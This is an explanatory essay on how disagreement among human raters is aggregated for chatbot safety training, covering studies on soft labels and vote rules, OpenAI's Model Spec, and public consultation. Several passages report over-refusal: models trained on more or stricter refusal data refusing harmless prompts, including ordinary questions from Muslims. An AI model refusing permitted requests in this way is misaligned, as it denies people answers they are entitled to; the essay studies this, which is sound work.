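Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained chatbots on the same ratings processed in different ways. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five prompt-response pairs. The prompts all concerned gender and came from red-teaming and bias datasets. An uncensored model wrote the responses, sometimes under instructions such as answering as someone who believes in patriarchy.

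Participants rated how strongly they agreed that a response was toxic on a five-point scale. Each of the 1,761 pairs had 3.1 raters on average, and the raters gave different answers on about 85% of the pairs. The researchers then used DPO to train seven uncensored models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on five versions of the data. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1.

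The table shows how far toxicity fell compared with the untrained models. The middle column is an estimate, based on the paper's totals, of how many labels were available under each treatment.

| Treatment | Labels available | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings kept | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rating per pair | 1,761 | 0.146 |
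| Full consensus only | About 260 | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that discarding it weakens training. But keeping all ratings provided about 20 times as many labels as requiring full consensus, and the study didn't compare the treatments with equal numbers of labels. Requiring consensus may have done poorly mostly because it left too little data. A fairer test would train on 260 randomly chosen pairs with all their ratings.

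The comparison between averages and majority vote is more informative because both start from the same 1,761 pairs. Averages reduced toxicity about 45% more than majority vote did, and nearly as much as keeping all ratings did. The advantage therefore doesn't seem to depend on having three times as many labels. It also doesn't require keeping individual votes, since an average discards them too.

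Majority vote was at a disadvantage in this study because, with about three raters and five possible answers, there is often no majority. If raters spread their answers evenly over the scale, three of them would give three different answers 48% of the time. Two raters who disagree always tie. The researchers settled ties at random, which may explain why majority vote did little better than picking one rating. Majority vote among three raters could perform quite differently on a yes-or-no question.

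Lower toxicity is also an incomplete measure of success, because a chatbot could achieve it by refusing every question about gender. Ali and colleagues don't report refusals. GPT-4o-mini's scores matched those of two human experts 85% of the time on 50 responses, so they are a reasonable rough measure. But a single score for each response can't show whether the people whose ratings a majority vote would discard were any happier with the result. To find out, the researchers would need to show the trained models' answers to new raters from different groups.

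How disagreement between raters was handled affected the models' toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than those trained on men's, while the difference in toxicity between keeping all ratings and taking a majority vote was 0.084.

### Soft labels, protected groups and adjustable models

A soft label of 0.6 means that 60% of raters called an item unsafe. If every item has the same number of raters, training on soft labels is equivalent to training on all the individual votes. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that training on soft labels should be the normal practice, because the spread of answers describes a divided public better than any single vote does.

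Soft labels can make predictions worse on items that nobody disputes. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested soft labels on Arabic comments that might be sexist and found that they moved classifiers' predictions closer to raters' labels on disputed comments but further away on unanimous ones. The classifiers also marked more comments as disputed than the raters had. A safety filter with the same fault would make less confident predictions about plainly dangerous requests, which could matter more than its improvement on borderline ones.

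Soft labels are also easier to use in a classifier than in refusal training. A classifier can output a 60% chance that people would object, and the developer can set a cutoff. A chatbot trained on a 60/40 mixture of refusals and answers to the same request may refuse at random, so the developer still has to decide how it should respond.

An objective that protects the worst-off group makes that decision in favour of whichever group the chatbot serves least well. It trains the chatbot to maximise:

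the lowest value, across all groups, of the group's average score for the chatbot's responses

Suppose believers rate the joke about the founder 0 out of 10 and a refusal 6, while everyone else rates the joke 8 and the refusal 2. If 40% of people are believers, the joke has the higher average, 4.8 to 3.6. But its lowest group score is 0, compared with 2 for the refusal, so the worst-group objective favours refusing, even if believers are only 1% of the public. If both groups gave the sermon joke a 7, both methods would choose it instead.

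This approach requires the developer to decide which groups count and to assume that a score of 6 means the same thing in every group. It also treats each group as having one opinion, although most disagreement in the studies of raters was within groups. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed such an objective, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024. According to Zhang and colleagues, research on this and similar methods had relied on simulated disagreement, in which the researchers decided what people disagreed about and how often. That research is therefore weak evidence about real disputes over harm.

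A developer could also let users adjust the chatbot. If a user's preference is part of the model's input, it is no longer hidden context, and the model can learn to tell the founder joke to one person and the sermon joke to another. Ali and colleagues describe existing proposals for such models as largely theoretical. Adjustable settings suit disputes about offence better than disputes about weapons or fraud, where the person at risk is usually not the one choosing the setting.

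### From vote rules to refusals

The any-unsafe rule puts more requests into refusal training, so it should make a chatbot refuse more harmless requests, a fault known as over-refusal. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, 200 of them borderline, majority vote with three raters per prompt would label about 303 prompts unsafe, and the any-unsafe rule about 460. The 460 include about 86 prompts that 95% of people consider harmless, compared with about four under majority vote.

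There is good evidence that adding refusals to the training data can increase over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on different numbers of harmful requests paired with brief refusals. The model answered 48% of the safe but dangerous-sounding prompts in the XSTest benchmark after training on 256 examples, but only 16% after training on 2,048. It complied with at most 3% of harmful requests however many examples it was trained on, so the extra examples made it hardly any safer.

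The wording of the refusals mattered even more. When the model was trained on 256 to 1,024 examples whose responses explained the problem without stating a refusal, it answered 71% to 75% of the safe prompts. A developer who labels cautiously might therefore avoid much of the over-refusal by writing responses this way.

Models trained to refuse harmful requests seem to refuse some harmless ones too because the two can look alike. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) finds that training a model to refuse toxic prompts also affects prompts that only look toxic. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that models are more likely to refuse a harmless request the closer it is in meaning to cues they have learned to associate with refusal. Many harmless prompts probably resemble disputed ones, so adding disputed prompts to refusal training could make a model refuse more harmless requests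 than adding the same number of plainly harmful prompts would, though none of these experiments tested this.

A more direct test would change only the labels. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) compared labels from written rules with labels from an LLM judge by training the same model on each. In their main test, models trained on 465 pairs labelled by the rules refused about 41% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, and 85% of toxic prompts. But the rules were themselves applied to a language model's judgments, so neither set of labels came from counting human votes.

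None of these experiments trained one chatbot on any-unsafe labels and another on majority labels from the same human votes, then compared their refusals. The claim that the any-unsafe rule leads to over-refusal is therefore an inference from separate results.

There is less evidence for the corresponding concern that majority vote leads a chatbot to miss harms to minorities. Majority labels can overrule a minority, as they would have for the believers in the joke example. Ali and colleagues found that models trained on majority labels were more toxic than those trained on all ratings, but they didn't measure who was harmed. A model trained on majority labels might also learn some of the minority's view from other examples.

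Over-refusal can also harm minorities. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and found that their unnecessary refusals varied between demographic groups. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data, so a model may learn to treat a mention of either group as a sign of harm. The any-unsafe rule could make this worse if raters disagree especially often about prompts that mention these groups. A chatbot trained under that rule could then refuse to answer Muslims' ordinary questions about Islam, even though the rule was meant to protect them from insults.

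Researchers could compare the rules directly by training the same model on equal numbers of examples labelled under each rule, then counting its refusals of harmless prompts and its harmful answers. They would also need people from the affected groups to judge the disputed answers, because an LLM judge may favour one side. When Zhang and colleagues gave an LLM judge pairs of responses where people disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, it chose the compliant response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A chatbot that refused whenever any rater objected would lose most of those comparisons, even where many people thought refusing was right.

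## Developers' policies, public consultations and the dispute over whose judgment should count

Besides combining its raters' votes, a developer has to decide how its chatbot should handle requests that divide people. OpenAI and Anthropic settle many of these cases in advance, in published documents. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written "constitution" of principles, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents. OpenAI first published its equivalent, the Model Spec, in 2024 and last revised it on 29 October 2026.

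### Fixed limits and adjustable defaults

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec sorts its rules by who can override them. Neither users nor developers (the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models) can override hard rules. Most of these are prohibitions, such as those on contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm. Defaults apply until someone asks for something else.

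| Kind of rule | What can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Nothing a user or developer says | No help with making a bomb |
| User-level default | An explicit instruction | Objectivity |
| Guideline | An instruction, or cues in the conversation | Tone |

Under the Spec, a user who asks to be roasted should normally get insults, despite a default rule against abuse. A user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without having to justify the idea ethically. Raters using their own judgment might well disagree about whether the tobacco plan is acceptable, but anyone applying the Spec has to rate it acceptable.

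OpenAI reorganised the latest version of its Model Spec around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it philosophically and practically similar to the previous version. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed rules on style because, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it thinks how a model responds should depend on the user's language, culture and preferences.

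The rules on viewpoint are stricter. A user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't guess which one the user would like to hear. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that users who have called themselves committed Democrats, for example, should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless they explicitly ask for a partisan view.

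### Who writes the rules

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec. Dozens of people have written parts of it, and staff from across the company approve the final text. OpenAI reports that staff can often reach consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely. But consensus among staff is weak evidence that the public would agree.

In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. A rule may therefore be strict because a request is dangerous or because the answer would embarrass the company, and a rater who applies the rule gives the same label in both cases.

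OpenAI has consulted people outside the company too. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published in February, described pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which OpenAI acknowledged did not yet reflect a broad range of perspectives. *Model Release Notes* (2026) attributes several changes in September 2025 to public input from Collective Alignment, but covers this in a single line and doesn't describe the participants or their objections. A reader would also need to know which objections the company rejected to judge how much influence a consultation had, since a company can easily adopt suggestions it already agreed with.

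Bachmann and colleagues cite a framework that ranks public involvement in AI from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. OpenAI's process is closer to consultation, because the company decides which suggestions to accept.

The Spec isn't meant to document how raters work. It leaves out OpenAI's exact training recipe and many internal policy distinctions, so the figures on agreement come from separate publications, such as OpenAI's 2025 report on clinicians' ratings. But the Spec does set a standard that raters could test. Apart from judgment calls at the margins, one reader should be able to write an answer to a realistic prompt that another reader recognises as clearly inside or outside the rules. OpenAI could have people label the same responses under the Spec and publish their chance-corrected agreement, with separate figures for borderline prompts. Those separate figures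 would help test Mowshowitz's complaint that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases.

A chatbot also might not follow its developer's published rules. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models don't yet fully follow the October 2026 version.

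### One policy that raters apply

The simplest answer to whose judgment should count is that the developer decides and raters apply its policy, even if they disagree with it. Röttger and colleagues recommend this rule-based labelling for companies with a policy to enforce. OpenAI makes a good case for having a written policy, although it doesn't discuss raters. It argues that a more intelligent model won't necessarily make better trade-offs between values, because these questions have no answer that everyone accepts. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide which content to refuse, and people would have nothing specific to debate. A written rule also lets users tell whether a refusal they dislike is a mistake or company policy.

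Ali and colleagues object that small groups of developers often define these norms, which can exclude the views of underrepresented people. They say that Anthropic's Constitutional AI method bypasses disagreement by fixing its principles in advance. A defender could reply that every chatbot follows somebody's norms, and that outsiders can at least criticise published ones. OpenAI says it has made many changes to the Spec in response to public feedback.

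This reply addresses concerns about secrecy better than concerns about power. Critics can point to the exact rule they oppose, but OpenAI still decides whether to change it. Defaults that users can change don't fully solve the problem either, because a user who never asks for anything different gets the company's choice.

### A verdict that represents the public

Bachmann and colleagues start from an imbalance of power, in which a small number of people make most of the important decisions about AI systems that affect society broadly. The researchers want the public to have a say throughout development, including on whether to build a system at all, which labels to use and where to collect them. For disputed requests, this could, for example, mean letting a representative sample of the public vote on each type.

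Such a vote would probably represent the public better than crowdworkers do. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which American workers on Mechanical Turk were disproportionately white and young. A vote of 1,000 randomly chosen people would usually be within about three percentage points of the whole population's view.

But a faith followed by 1% of the population would have only about ten members in the sample. If six of the ten objected to a joke, the share of all believers who object could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. Their ten votes would also rarely change the outcome. A company with users in many countries also has to decide which public to sample, because a single worldwide vote would let large countries outvote small ones.

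Voters may also lack relevant knowledge. Bachmann and colleagues accept that most people affected by AI aren't experts, and suggest having them discuss the issues before deciding, or having advocacy groups or regulators represent them. Discussion could help when voters have missed a reference, but not when they understand a minority's view and don't share it. Participants would also become less typical of the public as they learned more, so their decision would show what people might think after discussion rather than what they think now.

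### More weight for the people harmed

Fleisig and colleagues argue that an ordinary average ignores how some people know more about the subject and some have more to lose from the model's decisions. They also challenge the idea that a rater far from the average must be biased. If that rater belongs to the community a text is about and understands it better than the others, the average itself may be biased. The study of disabled raters and ableist comments supports this argument.

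The weight is difficult to choose. Suppose believers are 5% of the public, and 80% of them want the chatbot to refuse a certain joke, as do 20% of everyone else. With equal votes, 23% want a refusal. Refusal would win only if each believer's vote counted more than 19 times as much as anyone else's. If believers were 30% of the public, a weight of about 2.4 would be enough. A modest fixed weight would protect large minorities but do almost nothing for small ones, and a weight big enough to protect a small minority would let that minority decide almost alone.

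Bachmann and colleagues propose setting the weights democratically, for example through a council of citizens with expert advisers. Although this seems to return the decision to the majority, people may be fairer when they choose a general rule before knowing which disputes it will affect. Someone who wouldn't side with a minority about a particular joke might still agree that the judgments of a joke's targets deserve extra weight.

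A refusal can also hurt the people it is meant to protect, so it is not always clear who bears the harm. Members of the same group may disagree about whether a refusal or an answer is worse. When Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within groups of raters, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. Giving a group more weight mostly gives more influence to its more common view.

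Fleisig and colleagues also criticize their own approach, because collecting more opinions from minorities can burden them and reduce their privacy, especially if the resulting chatbot doesn't serve them any better. They suggest using methods that need less data and giving communities more control over the data they provide. They also want participants to help define the problem and evaluate the results, rather than only supply labels. But these steps take time, and Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are under pressure to collect data quickly.

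### Letting users and communities choose

A developer may not need to choose between people who want different things from a chatbot. Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models could adopt a particular perspective on request. Ali and colleagues cite research in which the preferences of 21 language models varied significantly less than those of 15,000 people in five countries. A single standard set of behaviours is therefore likely to suit some people much better than others.

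Varying behaviour by community risks treating each community as if its members agreed. The low agreement within political, racial and gender groups suggests that a "conservative" or "women's" setting would be wrong for many people who received it. Individual settings avoid this problem, but a model that infers them may resort to stereotypes or tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI's rule that users must ask explicitly for a viewpoint is a sensible safeguard, but it helps only people who know what to ask for, and it doesn't apply in the same way to tone, which the model can adjust from context.

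Developers can also choose settings for their own products. A religious school could tell its chatbot to avoid jokes about any faith, while a comedy-writing service could allow them. The pupils might not share the school's standards, but the school is closer to its pupils than OpenAI is.

Individual choice works less well when someone else bears the consequences. A user who asks for a roast has agreed to be insulted, but someone who asks for abuse aimed at a neighbour can't agree on the neighbour's behalf. So supporters of adjustable behaviour still need some limits that nobody can change, and the original question of who should decide applies to those limits too.

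### A joke about a religion

The February 2025 Spec had a rule on hateful content that is relevant to the earlier example of a user who wants jokes about a religion's founder for a comedy night. The rule, quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's law blog post *AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions* (2025), banned hateful content aimed at protected groups, including religious ones, and covered insults and demeaning language. It made exceptions for critical, analytical and educational uses.

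Two careful raters could apply that rule differently. One might pass the jokes because they mock a historical figure rather than his followers. The other might decide that ridiculing the founder demeans everyone who reveres him. OpenAI could settle this by adding an example about religious satire, but that would mean taking a side.

A representative vote would probably allow the jokes if most people saw nothing wrong with them. Giving believers' votes extra weight could reverse the result, depending on the number of believers and the size of the weight. Neither procedure can show which answer is correct in a dispute about values.

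Adjustable behaviour fits this case best. The comedian can get the jokes without the chatbot offering them to believers who didn't ask. Believers may still hear them at the comedy night, but the comedian decides whether to perform them, as with jokes from any other source. This argument is strongest for mild jokes and much weaker for material that encourages an audience to despise believers, who could suffer from that hostility without ever using the chatbot.

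The developer therefore still needs a fixed line between mockery and hatred. A consultation would be most useful here, particularly if it included enough members of small faiths to show how they disagree among themselves. Participants could judge jokes ranging from gentle to vicious, and the developer could publish where it drew the line and which groups disagreed.

### Instructions for a dangerous chemical

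Suppose a user asks how to make a poisonous chemical and the chatbot describes a procedure. Chemists should judge whether the procedure would work, because that is a question of fact and not one to settle by a representative vote. They may still disagree about how much a partial explanation would help a beginner.

Giving extra weight to the judgments of potential victims doesn't help much either, because nobody knows in advance who they will be. Almost anyone could be among them, and giving everyone extra weight changes nothing. Some people, such as emergency workers, face a higher risk and may know more about the consequences, but this doesn't qualify them to judge a chemical procedure.

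Adjustable behaviour would be dangerous here because a poisoner could choose any setting that released the instructions, so the most permissive option would determine the risk for everyone. A community that chose fewer restrictions would expose people outside it to that risk. A user could claim to be a chemist, but OpenAI notes that its models rarely know a user's full situation or intentions. A hard rule is the safest choice, even though it will sometimes block a chemist with a legitimate reason to ask.

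Whoever writes the rule still has to decide how much information is too much. Explaining which household cleaners produce a toxic gas when mixed can prevent accidents, but it also tells a poisoner what to use. Under a policy as strict as the one in the CourtGuard relabelling, even a warning not to mix them might count as unsafe. Chemists can estimate how much the explanation would help each kind of user, but they have no special authority to decide how much poisoning risk is acceptable in exchange for fewer accidents.

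Since almost everyone shares that risk, the public has a good claim to set the acceptable level. Chemists would advise on what different answers would make possible, and the developer could then turn the decision into a detailed policy. Raters without chemistry training would need to check only for obvious features, such as whether a reply lists quantities or steps, and would send anything less obvious to a chemist.
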